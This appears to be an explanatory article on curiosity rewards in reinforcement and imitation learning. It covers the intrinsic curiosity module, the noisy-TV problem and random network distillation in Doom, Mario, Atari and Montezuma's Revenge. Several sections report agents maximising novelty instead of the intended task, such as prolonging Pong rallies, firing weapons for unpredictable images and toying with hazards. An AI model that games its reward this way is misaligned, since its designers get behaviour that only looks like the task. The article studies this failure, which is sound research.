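# Curiosity rewards in imitation learning, and how they can reward novelty instead of the task

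## Background: rewards, demonstrations and curiosity

A curiosity reward is a number that a learning program computes from its own prediction errors and learns to maximise. The program predicts what it will see next, and the size of its error is the reward. Researchers first proposed such rewards around 1990 to encourage exploration in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. Since 2020, some researchers have also used them in imitation learning, where a program learns a task from recordings of an expert. The combination seems odd at first, because exploring takes the program into situations that the recordings don't cover.

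### A maze with one reward in it

In *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017) trained programs to find a vest in a maze from the video game Doom. The maze has nine rooms connected by corridors, and the task has all the parts of a reinforcement learning problem.

The learning program is called the agent. At each time step it receives a state, which is a description of its situation. In the Doom maze, the state is the current picture on the screen and the three pictures before it. The agent responds with an action, which in the maze is to move forward, move left, move right or do nothing. The rule that links states to actions is called the policy, and the agent learns by changing it. After each action the agent receives a reward, which is a single number. In the maze, the reward is 1 for reaching the vest and 0 at every other step.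 An attempt, called an episode, ends when the agent reaches the vest or after 2,100 steps.

The 1 at the vest is a task reward, meaning that it expresses what the designers want (the papers usually say "extrinsic reward"). What the agent maximises is the return, the total of all rewards still to come, and most methods discount it so that later rewards count for less:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

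r₀ is the reward at the present step, r₁ is the reward one step later, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.99, a vest 50 steps away is worth about 0.61 and a vest 350 steps away about 0.03, so a shorter route to the vest is worth more. *Random Expert Distillation* (Wang, Ciliberto and colleagues, 2019) gives the usual formal version, a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, a reward function, a distribution over starting states, and γ.

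From the farthest room, even a perfect policy needs about 350 steps to reach the vest. An untrained agent moves mostly at random, and its return is 0 unless it happens to reach the vest within 2,100 steps. The learning algorithm strengthens actions that led to reward, so while every attempt returns 0, it has nothing to strengthen. A policy that walks down corridors gets the same return as one that rubs against a wall. Barto (2012), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, calls this the problem of delayed rewards and notes that much of the field exists to deal with it.

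The best-known remedy is for the agent to learn to predict its return and to treat any rise in that prediction as a reward. Once the agent has found the vest a few times, it starts to predict reward at the doorway of that room, then in the corridor before the doorway, and so on back to the start. But this process can't begin until the agent has found the vest. Designers can also add smaller rewards along the way, such as a reward for getting closer to the vest. But in a maze, heading straight for the vest often leads into a wall, and Pathak and colleagues point out that for many real problems nobody can construct such a reward.

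### Learning from recordings of an expert

Someone who knows the maze could show the learner the way. A demonstration is a recorded sequence of an expert's states and actions, in this case a walk from the start to the vest. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) describes the strict form of the problem, in which the learner has a fixed set of recordings, cannot ask the expert for more, and gets no reward signal. Two approaches meet these conditions.

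Behavioural cloning copies the expert's actions by training a policy as a classifier, with each recorded state as the input and the expert's action as the correct label. Its weakness is that errors compound. If the policy picks a wrong action with probability ε in the states the expert visited, one would expect about Tε mistakes in a run of T steps. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, explain why the number can reach T²ε. A mistake changes what the agent sees next. For example, a wrong turn can take it into a room the expert never entered. The recordings don't show what to do there, so the agent may keep making mistakes until the episode ends. Each of the T steps has a probability ε of starting up to T bad steps, which gives T²ε. For a 350-step walk with an error rate of one in ten thousand, T²ε is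 about 12 mistakes per run, while Tε is 0.035.

This is a worst case. A clone that can easily get back to states the expert visited will do much better, but on some problems the extra cost does grow with the square of T. Ross and colleagues propose a fix called DAgger, which lets the learner act, asks the expert what to do in the states the learner reached, and adds the answers to the training data. DAgger works well, but it needs an expert who is available during training, so recorded demonstrations alone are not enough.

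Inverse reinforcement learning first infers a reward function under which the expert's behaviour scores higher than the alternatives, then trains an agent on that function by ordinary reinforcement learning. Every recorded walk in the maze ends at the vest, so a reward located at the vest would explain all of them. An agent that maximises this reward can recover from a wrong turn, since the vest is still worth reaching from the wrong room. Ho and Ermon explain that, more generally, single-step errors do not compound because the inferred function scores whole trajectories. Many of these algorithms need a lot of computation because they run a full round of reinforcement learning each time they adjust the reward. With only a few recordings and very flexible reward functions to choose from, an algorithm can also easily overfit the recordings and infer the wrong reward.

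Ho and Ermon's method, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), trains a classifier to distinguish the expert's state-action pairs from the agent's, and rewards the agent for behaviour that the classifier labels as the expert's. Training alternates between the classifier and the agent, ideally until the classifier can no longer distinguish the agent's pairs from the expert's. On a simulated humanoid, GAIL matched the expert with every amount of data Ho and Ermon tried, while behavioural cloning never exceeded 60 per cent of expert performance.

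If the classifier becomes too accurate, it gives every attempt about the same low score, so the agent can't tell how to improve. Peng, Kanazawa and colleagues (2018) address this in *Variational Discriminator Bottleneck* by limiting how much information about each state reaches the classifier. They call this method variational adversarial imitation learning (VAIL). When a simulated humanoid learned a backflip from a single motion-capture clip, its average joint error was 0.36 radians with VAIL and 0.74 with GAIL.

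GAIL and VAIL both reward the agent for resembling the expert. Their reward shifts throughout training as the classifier keeps learning, and Wang and colleagues list instability among GAIL's known problems. Both methods are natural baselines for a method that gets its reward from another source.

### Rewards that the agent computes for itself

Psychologists distinguish working for a prize from doing something for its own sake. Barto argues that reinforcement learning can handle both without changes to its algorithms. In the theory, the "environment" is everything outside the component that learns from reward, which can include other parts of the same robot. The reward can therefore come from a module inside the robot. Such a reward is intrinsic because the agent computes it instead of receiving it from the task.

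Pathak and colleagues divide most intrinsic rewards into two groups, those given for novel states and those based on how well the agent predicts the consequences of its actions. *From Psychological Curiosity to Artificial Curiosity* (Sun, Qian and Miao, 2022) draws a similar distinction between novelty and surprise. Novelty is higher the less often and the less recently the agent has met something similar, as with a room it has never entered. Surprise is a mismatch with what the agent expected, as when a familiar door opens onto the wrong room. A model predicts badly what it has not trained on, so in practice the two mostly coincide, and a reward for prediction error works as a reward for novelty.

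The idea of rewarding prediction error goes back to *A possibility for implementing curiosity and boredom in model-building neural controllers* (Schmidhuber, 1991). The system has a controller, which chooses actions, and a world model, which learns to predict what those actions will lead to. *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, a second paper from the same year (Schmidhuber, 1991), describes a scheme in which the controller receives reward whenever the model's prediction differs from what happens. The model keeps learning, so its predictions about a place usually improve and the reward there shrinks. The controller then gets "bored", in Schmidhuber's word, and turns to parts of the world that the model cannot yet predict. In the Doom maze, a first walk down a corridor would produce large errors and a tenth walk almost none, and by then the next room would give more reward. An agent like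 this might well reach the vest without the vest's own reward playing any part.

The second paper also names the flaw. Some parts of a world are random, the model goes on failing there however long it trains, and the controller goes on collecting reward although nothing remains to learn. Schmidhuber's remedy was to pay for improvement. An extra network estimates how reliable the world model's predictions are in each situation, and the reward becomes

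reward = task reward (if there is any) + change in the estimated reliability.

He tested this in a small simulated world of 100 states whose reactions were partly random and partly deterministic. The world model's error on the deterministic reactions fell up to ten times faster than under random exploration, because the agent soon concentrated on the states where it could still learn something. The agent had no task, so the result is evidence that rewarding improvement builds good models quickly, but it doesn't show that a good model leads to good performance on a task.

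*Self-Motivated Development Through Rewards for Predictor Errors / Improvements* (Schmidhuber, 2005) dates the two principles to 1990 and 1991. Schmidhuber writes that the error-based principle "implicitly and optimistically" assumed that a model with a high error was about to improve. Both principles also assume that building a world model is worthwhile. He mentions other experiments in which a curiosity reward also sped up the collection of external reward, so this second assumption sometimes holds, but it is still an assumption about the environment.

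Rewarding improvement in prediction is sounder than rewarding prediction error, but harder to do. In 2017 Pathak and colleagues wrote that they knew of no computationally feasible way to measure improvement. They went back to rewarding error in their intrinsic curiosity module, and tried to keep irrelevant noise out of the predictions by choosing carefully what to predict.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

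The error-based reward mixes two kinds of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty can be removed with more data, such as an agent's uncertainty about what lies behind a door it has never opened. Aleatoric uncertainty remains however much data the agent collects, as when it tries to predict the next frame of white noise on a television screen.

If a model predicts a single number and one measures its squared error, the two parts separate exactly:

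expected squared error = variance of the outcome + (average outcome − prediction)²

Training shrinks only the gap in the second term, because the variance is a property of the environment. Suppose a lamp in the maze is on (1) or off (0) with equal probability at every step. The best prediction is 0.5, and the squared error is then 0.25 at every step for as long as the agent stays there. The unopened door may produce a larger error at first, but that error is near zero after a few visits. An agent that maximises prediction error will therefore tend to end up at the lamp. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem, after an experiment with a television in a maze. An agent rewarded for improvement in its predictions would stop earning reward at the lamp, since the error there stops falling.

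The division is less clear in a real network than in the formula. A pattern may be perfectly regular but too complicated for the model to learn, and Schmidhuber's 2005 paper lists such computational limits, along with noise, as a source of errors that never go away. It is hard for the agent to tell which of the two is causing its errors.

### A high score and what it proves

Suppose an agent in the Doom maze maximises only a curiosity reward and reaches the vest in most episodes. Its score then equals that of an agent that has learned to fetch the vest, so the score on the original maze is not enough to tell them apart. Putting a noisy screen in a side room would reveal the difference, because the curious agent would stop to watch it while the other continued to the vest. More training might also reveal it, as the route to the vest became familiar and stopped earning a curiosity reward.

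Demonstrations make the problem worse. A world model trained on an expert's recordings should predict well along the expert's route and badly away from it, so a reward for its prediction errors encourages the agent to leave the route. If the agent still scores well, it may have learned the task from the expert, or the task may happen to reward novelty.

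## The intrinsic curiosity module in Doom and Super Mario

The intrinsic curiosity module (ICM) is a group of small neural networks that runs alongside an agent and computes a reward for each step the agent takes. Pathak and colleagues built it for agents that learn from screen images, where predicting the next image pixel by pixel is hard and mostly unnecessary. ICM compresses each image into a short list of numbers and then predicts those numbers, so the agent's surprise depends on what information the compression keeps.

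### How ICM computes a reward

At each step, ICM receives the state s, the agent's action a and the next state s′. In the Doom maze, a state consists of four greyscale images, each 42 by 42 pixels.

The encoder φ turns a state into 288 numbers called features. Applying it to s and s′ gives φ(s) and φ(s′).

The inverse model takes φ(s) and φ(s′) and guesses which action led from one to the other. In Doom it outputs four probabilities, one per action, and its loss is

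L_I = −log(probability given to the action that the agent took)

A model that gives every action a probability of ¼ has a loss of about 1.39, and one that gives the right action a probability of 0.99 has a loss of about 0.01. The action is already known, so predicting it is useful only for training the encoder. The inverse model can identify the action only if the features keep information about how actions change the screen, so reducing L_I makes the encoder keep it.

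The forward model takes φ(s) and a and predicts φ(s′). With φ̂(s′) for the prediction, its loss is

L_F = ½ ‖φ̂(s′) − φ(s′)‖²

The double bars mean: take the difference for each feature, square it and add up the squares. The curiosity reward is the same quantity multiplied by a positive constant η:

r = (η/2) ‖φ̂(s′) − φ(s′)‖²

Suppose there are only two features, η is 1, and the agent turns a corner for the first time. The forward model predicts (0.5, 0.5), and the actual features are (0.2, 0.9). The differences are 0.3 and 0.4. Their squares are 0.09 and 0.16, and the reward is half the sum of these squares, 0.125. After the model has trained on this corner, it predicts (0.25, 0.85). Both differences are now 0.05, and the reward for turning the corner falls to 0.0025, a fiftieth of what it was.

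Pathak and colleagues write the whole learning problem as a single objective:

minimise −λ × (expected sum of rewards) + (1 − β) L_I + β L_F

The first term trains the policy and the other two train ICM. λ, set to 0.1, weights the policy's learning against ICM's. β, set to 0.2, weights the forward loss against the inverse loss, so the inverse loss counts four times as much. *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents* (2025), which models exploration in simulated zebrafish, still uses the same two losses and the same β.

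The policy and all the parts of ICM keep training on what the agent encounters under the current policy. Because the encoder keeps changing, the reward for walking down a given corridor can shift even if the forward model has learned nothing new about it. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, call this feature drift an avoidable source of instability.

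The reward must not train the encoder. In *RIDE*, Raileanu and Rocktäschel (2020) reuse ICM's networks for a different reward and explain that otherwise the agent could collect reward by pushing its features far apart, without doing anything new. ICM's policy has a separate network and doesn't use the module's features, so ICM affects the policy only through the reward.

Later descriptions disagree on whether the forward loss also trains the encoder. Raileanu and Rocktäschel describe ICM as if it does, while Ivashkov, Balestriero and Schölkopf (2026) say in *Sensorimotor World Models* that the encoder learns from the inverse loss alone. Either way, the encoder needs the inverse loss. When Ivashkov and colleagues trained an encoder with only a forward loss on images of a single moving dot, it mapped every image to the same point. Such features are perfectly predictable, so a curiosity reward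 computed from them would be zero everywhere.

### Why the features come from an inverse model

Pathak and colleagues divide everything that can change on the screen into three groups: things the agent controls, such as its own position; things it can't control but that can affect it, such as a vehicle with another driver; and things it can't control and that don't affect it, such as leaves moving in a breeze. They want the features to cover the first two groups and leave out the third. An agent rewarded for its errors in predicting pixels would keep earning reward by watching the leaves, as it would with a noisy TV.

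The inverse model is supposed to do this sorting automatically. Leaves move the same way whether the agent steps left or right, so their movement doesn't help identify the action, and predicting the action doesn't train the encoder to represent them. If the features leave them out, the forward model doesn't have to predict them, so they produce no error and no reward.

The cleanest test of this argument comes from Ivashkov and colleagues, who showed an encoder one dot that moved according to the actions and another that moved at random. The features ignored the random dot and varied along two main directions, matching the two coordinates of the controlled dot. With two independently controlled dots, there were four main directions. However, the encoder was trained on both the forward and inverse losses, and encoding a random dot would raise the forward loss, so the inverse loss may not be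 the only reason the features ignored it.

The argument is weaker for the vehicle. The inverse loss makes the encoder keep information that reveals the agent's action. A vehicle about to hit the agent matters a great deal, but until it does, its position may not reveal which key the agent pressed. Pathak and colleagues want the features to include such things, but their loss doesn't require this.

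### Finding the vest in Doom

In the main Doom experiment, the agent maximises the sum of the curiosity reward and the task reward. Pathak and colleagues made the task harder by moving the starting point. In the "dense" version, the agent starts at one of 17 places around the map, some of them close to the vest. In the "sparse" version, it always starts in a room 270 steps from the vest by the best route, and in the "very sparse" version, 350 steps away.

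They compared three agents, all trained with A3C, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The first had no curiosity reward, the second had one based on predicting pixels, without an inverse model, and the third had ICM. They trained each agent three times per version.

In the dense version, the ICM agent learned much faster than plain A3C. In the sparse version, plain A3C never learned to reach the vest. The ICM agent reached it every time, and the pixel-predicting agent learned about as quickly as the ICM agent. In the very sparse version, the ICM agent achieved a perfect score in two of its three runs, and the other two agents failed completely.

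Pathak and colleagues ran a control experiment to test whether any extra reward could help the agent find the vest, simply by making its behavior more varied. In the sparse version, they replaced the curiosity reward with random numbers from several distributions. None of those agents reached the vest, so the prediction errors must have carried useful information.

Three runs is a small sample, but other groups have repeated the result. Savinov, Raichuk and colleagues (2018) reimplemented ICM with a different learning algorithm in *Episodic Curiosity through Reachability* and reached 100 per cent success in all three versions. Raileanu and Rocktäschel also got 100 per cent, after about 60 million frames, while plain reinforcement learning and a reward for rarely visited states both failed. In *Flow-based Intrinsic Curiosity Module* (2019), the agent with inverse-model features learned to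 reach the vest in the sparse and very sparse versions but sometimes lost the ability later. Pixel prediction again failed in the very sparse version.

To test the argument about leaves, Pathak and colleagues replaced 40 per cent of the image with white noise in the sparse version of the task. The ICM agent still solved the task, but the pixel-predicting agent, which had solved it without the noise, struggled.

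These agents learned the task, but curiosity was only part of the reason. The maze stays the same in every episode and the vest is far from the start, so an agent that keeps looking for unfamiliar rooms will eventually find it. The task reward can then reinforce the route. When Pathak and colleagues removed the task reward, the agent still learned to walk along corridors and often crossed the whole map, while an agent acting randomly tended to get stuck against walls. The curious agent explored well, but it had no reason to prefer the room with the vest.

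### Super Mario without a score

In Super Mario Bros., the agent received only the curiosity reward. It had 14 actions, each representing a combination of buttons, and had to choose the same action up to 12 times in a row to make a long jump. It learned to get through more than 30 per cent of the first level. It also learned to dodge and kill enemies, although it received no reward for doing either.

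The Mario agent stopped at a pit 38 per cent of the way through the level. Crossing the pit takes a specific sequence of 15 to 20 key presses, and any mistake makes the agent fall in and die. The agent never saw the other side, so it couldn't learn from prediction errors there. A curiosity reward helps an agent find the next unfamiliar thing but, like the reward for reaching the vest, it doesn't help when that thing is too hard to reach by chance. Burda and colleagues later trained such agents for about a hundred times longer, and the best of them discovered 11 levels.

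Pathak and colleagues attribute the fighting skills to the curiosity reward. If Mario dies early, the agent sees only the start of the level, which the forward model already predicts well, so it has to stay alive to reach new scenery. Ending the episode at death may also have helped. The reward is a squared error, which is never negative, so death can only reduce the total reward or leave it unchanged. An agent could learn to avoid enemies for that reason alone. Burda and colleagues point out that an end-of-episode signal can reveal part of the task, and they write that earlier experiments without a task reward had neglected this.

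The level also suits a curious agent unusually well, because new scenery and the end of the level both lie to the right. An agent rewarded for novelty and an agent rewarded for finishing would both run right, so the distance covered doesn't show which of the two Pathak and colleagues had trained. Raileanu and Rocktäschel reproduced the result and concluded that the first level may be easier than people had believed, because every method they tried, including plain reinforcement learning on the game's reward, learned a similarly good policy within a million frames. When they combined ICM with the game's reward, the agent learned more slowly and ended with a lower score than agents trained with the other methods.

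### New levels and new maps

Pathak and colleagues also tested whether the agent had learned general skills or memorised one level. They trained a policy with the curiosity reward on Level 1, then ran it on Levels 2 and 3, first unchanged and then after more training with the same reward. For comparison, they trained agents from scratch on each level. The table gives the average distance Mario covered; on Level 1, the average was 711.

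| Training | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 policy, unchanged | 32 | 319 |
| Level 1 policy plus 1.5 million iterations on the new level | 466 | 98 |
| From scratch, 1.5 million iterations | 400 | 12 |
| From scratch, longer (3.5 million on Level 2, 5 million on Level 3) | 456 | 42 |

Level 2 takes place at night and looks very different from Level 1, which probably explains why the unchanged policy failed there. With some additional training, it overtook agents that had started from scratch, even those with more training in total, so some of what it learned on Level 1 was useful on Level 2.

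On Level 3, which looks like Level 1, the unchanged policy did well, but additional training reduced its distance from 319 to 98. Pathak and colleagues explain that the agent soon reached a point it couldn't get past. The forward model could already predict everything before that point, so the reward fell almost to zero and the policy gradually got worse, which they compare to boredom. This is the best evidence in the Mario experiments that the agent had learned to seek novelty rather than distance, because an agent that had learned to get as far as possible would have kept walking to the obstacle.

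Transfer worked better in Doom, where the agent again had a task reward. Pathak and colleagues trained an agent with curiosity alone on one map, then gave it the very sparse task on another map with a different layout and wall textures. It learned faster and reached a higher score than an ICM agent that started from scratch. An agent trained in the same way with pixel prediction failed completely on the new map.

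This transfer was to a single new map, and the agent had time to train on it. Raileanu and Rocktäschel tried a harder version in a simple grid world with chains of ten rooms and no task reward. When the rooms stayed the same in every episode, the ICM agent reached the sixth room. When the layout changed every episode, it reached only the second. On a similar task, they found that ICM's reward became very low early in training. A forward model that has learned how walking and doors work can predict a new maze quite well, so even rooms the agent has never entered may bring it little reward. In *The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Kayal, Pignatelli and Toni (2025) compared ICM with three other intrinsic rewards in the same family of grid worlds. A reward based on a plain count of visits to each state led to the best exploration when the observations were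 simple, but it did much worse with colour images.

### Noise that the agent sets off

The agent's actions didn't affect the white noise in Doom, so the test supports only the claim that ICM can ignore noise the agent doesn't influence, not that it is robust to noise in general. In *Curiosity in Hindsight*, Jarrett, Tallec and colleagues (2022) distinguish this kind of noise from noise that depends on where the agent is, such as an object moving around in one room, and noise that appears when the agent takes a particular action. They note that inverse-model features can filter out the first kind but may fail when the agent's own actions produce the noise.

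If the maze has a screen and a button that switches it to one of two pictures at random, a change of picture shows that the agent pressed the button. The screen therefore helps the inverse model to identify the action, and the inverse loss, which made the encoder ignore the leaves, pushes it to encode the screen. The encoder could record only that the picture had changed, which is easier to predict than the picture itself, but the inverse loss does not favour this.

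Suppose the two pictures have the features (0.2, 0.9) and (0.8, 0.1). The best prediction is halfway between them, at (0.5, 0.5). The reward is 0.125 for either picture, the same as at the unfamiliar corner before training. The corner's reward fell to 0.0025 with training, but the screen's stays at 0.125, just as the error at the random lamp stayed at 0.25.

Savinov and colleagues found this problem by accident. They trained an ICM agent in randomly generated 3D mazes where the standard actions include firing a weapon. The agent learned to fire until it ran out of ammunition, apparently because each shot produced an image that was hard to predict. In their mazes with very sparse rewards, ICM still raised the average score from 8.6 to 11.2, but their own method, which rewards reaching places that are many steps away, scored 24.7. Raileanu and Rocktäschel created the problem deliberately with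 a ball that changed to a random colour whenever the agent performed a certain action, and their ICM agent's performance dropped. Burda and colleagues also created it deliberately, using a television whose channel the agent could change.

When Savinov and colleagues removed the task reward, the ICM agent did worse than an agent with no reward at all, scoring 72 for the area it covered compared with 191. The scores were similar without the weapon, at 87 and 217. Based on the videos, they suspect that the ICM agent stayed close to walls with detailed textures, where a small movement changes the view the most. If so, the prediction error came from images that were hard to predict but not random. ICM rewards such images just as it rewards true randomness until the forward model learns them.

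### What the features leave out

An encoder that ignores leaves can also ignore things that matter. Burda and colleagues warn that inverse-model features may miss important parts of the environment that the agent cannot immediately affect. Rakelly and colleagues (2021), in *Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?*, tested this with a game in which the player moves a paddle to catch falling fruit. They trained an encoder with an inverse model on 50,000 random moves, froze it, and then trained an agent that saw only its features. The agent learned more slowly than agents with better features and ended with a lower score. Predictions of the fruit's position from the features also had a high error. The inverse model could identify the action from the paddle's movement alone, so the encoder didn't have to record the fruit's position precisely. Rakelly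 and colleagues point out that, in a self-driving car, such features might leave out the colour of a traffic light.

Inverse-model features can also fail to distinguish places that the agent moves between by its own actions. *Guaranteed Discovery of Control-Endogenous Latent States with Multi-Step Inverse Models* (Lamb, Islam and colleagues, 2022) describes six states arranged in a circle, with one action that moves clockwise and another anticlockwise. Suppose the encoder gives opposite states the same features, so that 1 looks like 4, 2 like 5 and 3 like 6. A clockwise step still looks different from an anticlockwise step everywhere, so the inverse model makes no mistakes and training doesn't push the encoder to separate the states. *Provable RL with Exogenous Distractors via Multistep Inverse Dynamics* (Efroni, Misra and colleagues, 2021) constructs a deterministic environment where merging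 states this way causes an exploration algorithm to miss one of them.

Unlike the agent in the fruit game, an ICM agent can still see the fruit or the traffic light, because its policy receives the full screen. But it loses the curiosity reward for finding out about them. In the circle, a forward model that has learned states 1 to 3 also predicts states 4 to 6 correctly, so the agent gets no curiosity reward for visiting them the first time. In Doom, the vest reveals little about whether the agent moved left or right, so the inverse loss barely trains the encoder to represent it. The agent has to come across the vest while exploring rooms, and only the task reward encourages it to go back.

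What the features keep also depends on whose actions the inverse model learns from. Ivashkov and colleagues caution that the choices of whoever produced the data can link an action to something it doesn't control, which the encoder may then keep. If a driver acts randomly, they brake as often at green lights as at red ones, so the light doesn't help the inverse model predict braking. But a competent driver brakes at red, and an inverse model trained on recordings of that driver might well keep the light.

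## Fifty-four environments with no task reward

In the Doom maze and in Super Mario, unfamiliar places lie on the way to the goal, but two games are too few to tell how common that is. Burda and colleagues studied 54 environments: 48 Atari games, Super Mario Bros., a version of Pong with a curious player on each side, two simulated robotics tasks, and two versions of a maze, one with a television added to test the effect of noise. In the mazes, the agents also received a reward for reaching the goal. In the other environments, they received only a curiosity reward, and the researchers used the game score only to measure performance.

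### Four ways to describe the screen

As in ICM, the reward was the forward model's squared error, which depends on the features the model has to predict. Burda and colleagues looked for features with three properties:

- **Compact:** there are few of them, and they leave out irrelevant detail.
- **Sufficient:** they include everything important.
- **Stable:** they don't change during training, so they avoid ICM's feature drift.

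They compared four feature spaces. The simplest is the raw pixels. Random features come from an encoder whose weights are set at random and never trained. A variational autoencoder (VAE) learns to compress each image into a short list of numbers from which a second network can rebuild the image. The fourth space uses the inverse-model features of ICM. The table gives the researchers' assessment of each.

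| | Pixels | Random features | VAE | Inverse model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compact | No | Maybe | Yes | Yes |
| Sufficient | Yes | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |
| Stable | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Burda and colleagues first tested all four on eight Atari games and Super Mario. Pixels worked badly in every game, probably because small irrelevant details dominated the errors. The VAE did no better than random or inverse-model features and was somewhat unstable, so the researchers used only random and inverse-model features on the full set of Atari games.

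Random features did surprisingly well, even though their encoder is never trained. Burda and colleagues suggest that a fixed target is easier for the forward model to learn, and that Atari images are simple enough for a random network to keep most of the important information. Training on the first Mario level gave agents with random or inverse-model features a head start on a level with similar colours. On a level with a different colour scheme, only the agents with inverse-model features had a head start.

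### What the agents did

The curious agent scored higher than random play in 75 per cent of the Atari games with inverse-model features, and in 70 per cent with random features. The appendix gives lower figures, 71 and 67 per cent, for most of the training period. In some games, the agent's scores were comparable to those of agents trained on the game score.

Random play is a weak baseline, though, and a narrow win counts as much as a large one in these percentages. In about a dozen games, the better of the two agents did not beat random play. In Atlantis and Ice Hockey, curious agents could do worse than random. Burda and colleagues suggest that such failures may occur because the score has little to do with what the agent explores, or because the agent explores badly. In some games, the agent seemed to minimise the score.

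The best results came from Super Mario. The agent that discovered 11 levels trained on 2,048 copies of the game in parallel instead of the usual 128, and it also found secret rooms and defeated bosses. In one of the robotics tasks, an agent with a paddle and two balls learned to keep hitting the balls. In the other, a simulated ant with eight joints developed a movement like walking. The ant's task reward measures progress along a track, but the curiosity reward did not favor that direction, so the task reward was a poor measure of what the ant had learned.

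Pong is the clearest example of what the agents were maximising. Against the game's built-in opponent, the curious agent's games kept getting longer while its score levelled off. Burda and colleagues conclude that it was maximising the number of bounces. Two of the researchers write in an OpenAI blog post, *Reinforcement learning with prediction-based rewards*, that the agent tried to prolong the game instead of winning. Prolonging the game and winning both require returning the ball, so the two goals look the same early in training. They conflict once the agent can win points, because winning a point ends the rally.

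When a single curious agent controlled both paddles, nothing limited the rallies, and they eventually lasted so long that the Atari emulator broke. It cycled through random background colours and ignored the players' actions.

In Bowling, the curious agent played better than agents trained on a clipped version of the score, in which large gains count no more than small ones. OpenAI thinks the agent was attracted to the scoreboard, which flashes in a hard-to-predict way after a strike. If so, the agent learned to bowl strikes because of a visual effect. According to OpenAI's blog post, a change in the score gives a curiosity reward only if the score is on the screen and the change is hard to predict. Without a scoreboard, an agent might have had little reason to aim at the pins.

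### Why a curious agent avoids dying

Atari environments normally send the agent a signal when an episode ends, and the agent's return stops at that point. In Breakout, this signal can reveal much of the task.

If an agent's only reward is 1 for every step it stays alive, and γ is 0.99, then staying alive forever is worth 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100, while dying after ten steps is worth about 9.6. In Breakout, the player uses a paddle to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks and loses a life by missing the ball. To stay alive, the agent has to keep returning the ball, which breaks bricks and scores points. Burda and colleagues point out that this constant reward is therefore enough for a high score, although it doesn't depend on bricks or points. If the reward at every step were negative, the agent would instead try to end the game as quickly as possible.

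A curious agent that receives an end-of-episode signal might avoid death just to keep collecting reward, as in Super Mario, so Burda and colleagues removed the signal. The agent's return then continued through its death into the next game, so dying was just another change of screen.

The agents still avoided dying, because it sent them back to the familiar start of the game. Suppose that a new area gives a curiosity reward of 0.1 per step, while the first 200 steps of the game give nothing. With a discount factor of 0.99, staying alive in the new area is worth about 10. An agent that dies needs 200 steps without reward to get back, which reduces the value to about 1.3. Early in training, the start is as unfamiliar as everything else, so the agent loses much less reward by dying.

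The agents still got some help from the game's design, because losing sends the player back to the start. The start is already familiar, so a curious agent earns less reward after failing, even when it receives no signal that it has failed.

### Novelty along the path to success

Burda and colleagues suggest that curiosity works so well in these games because game designers are good at setting up a curriculum that guides players through the task. Players who succeed get to see something new instead of the same thing again. In Breakout, each brick that disappears leaves a more complicated pattern, which is harder to predict, and losing the last life restores the familiar full wall. An agent looking for new patterns therefore breaks bricks and scores points as a by-product.

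This explanation fits both the successes and Pong, where the interesting part is the rally, not the point that ends it. But Burda and colleagues propose it cautiously and did not test it directly. One could test it, for example, with a Mario level that has varied scenery to the left of the start and a monotonous path to the finish on the right.

If the explanation is correct, a high score from a curious agent is weak evidence that anyone gave it the task, as with the vest in the Doom maze. Matusch, Ba and Hafner (2020), in *Evaluating Agents without Rewards*, compared agents over 100 million frames per game. In Breakout, an ICM agent without a task reward averaged 0.070 task reward per step, more than the 0.058 averaged by an agent trained on the task reward alone. Random play averaged 0.007.

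In Seaquest, a submarine game, the same comparison gave 0.18 for the ICM agent, 0.76 for the agent trained on the task reward and 0.15 for random play. A high score in Seaquest would therefore be good evidence that an agent was trained on the task. Each figure comes from a single agent, so small differences mean little, but the contrast between the two games is large.

Matusch and colleagues also measured how much the agents' play resembled human play, by comparing the set of screens each agent reached with the set a group of human players reached. In Breakout, the ICM agent without a task reward tied for the highest similarity score, although it had never seen a human play. An agent in the Atari imitation experiments could therefore reach the same screens as an expert without having learned from the expert.

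Across all the games Matusch and colleagues studied, the spread of an agent's play over different screens correlated with task reward at 0.54 and with human similarity at 0.89. They warn that judging a curious agent by the score it happens to earn works in a linear game like Mario but may fail where many tasks are possible.

### Montezuma's Revenge without the points

Montezuma's Revenge is a harder test because points are rare and the player can do many things that earn none. The first level has 24 rooms with keys, locked doors and moving skulls. In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents on this game with a different novelty reward. Random network distillation (RND) uses a fixed network with random weights and trains a second network to copy its output. The reward is the copying error, which is high for unfamiliar screens and falls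 as the second network trains on them. The fixed network always gives the same output for the same screen, so chance events can't keep the error high.

Without any task reward, the agents consistently found more than half of the rooms, and one run found 21. In four out of five runs of the best setting, the highest score in a single game was 6,700, compared with about 4,750 for an average human.

To reach new rooms, the agents had to do things that also earn points, such as picking up a key to open a door, so their scores rose for a while. Once those interactions became repetitive, they no longer brought a novelty reward, and the agents had no reason to continue. Burda and colleagues note that the scores were therefore not consistently high. An agent that had learned to collect points would have kept picking up the key in every game.

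In Montezuma's Revenge, the RND agent from Matusch and colleagues averaged 0.22 per step over its whole training without a task reward, and 4.24 with the task reward added. Their ICM agent scored almost nothing without a task reward.

The RND experiments also tested the end-of-episode signal. Agents explored more rooms when their return continued past a game over. Burda and colleagues explain this with a human player who attempts a difficult jump to reach a suspected secret room. If her future were worth nothing after a game over, she might never try it, but failing only means that she has to replay the familiar beginning. For points, however, the return should stop at a game over. Otherwise an agent could collect a reward near the start, die on purpose and repeat this in the next game.

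The researchers also noticed that agents given both the novelty reward and the task reward often kept playing with dangerous objects after collecting all the points they could reliably get. They jumped back and forth over a moving skull, moved between laser gates, and got on and off disappearing bridges. Burda and colleagues saw similar behaviour in the game Pitfall!, and suggest that dangerous situations stay novel because they are hard to reach and so rare in the agent's experience. In one recorded game, the novelty reward rose sharply when the agent narrowly escaped an enemy and when it lost a life.

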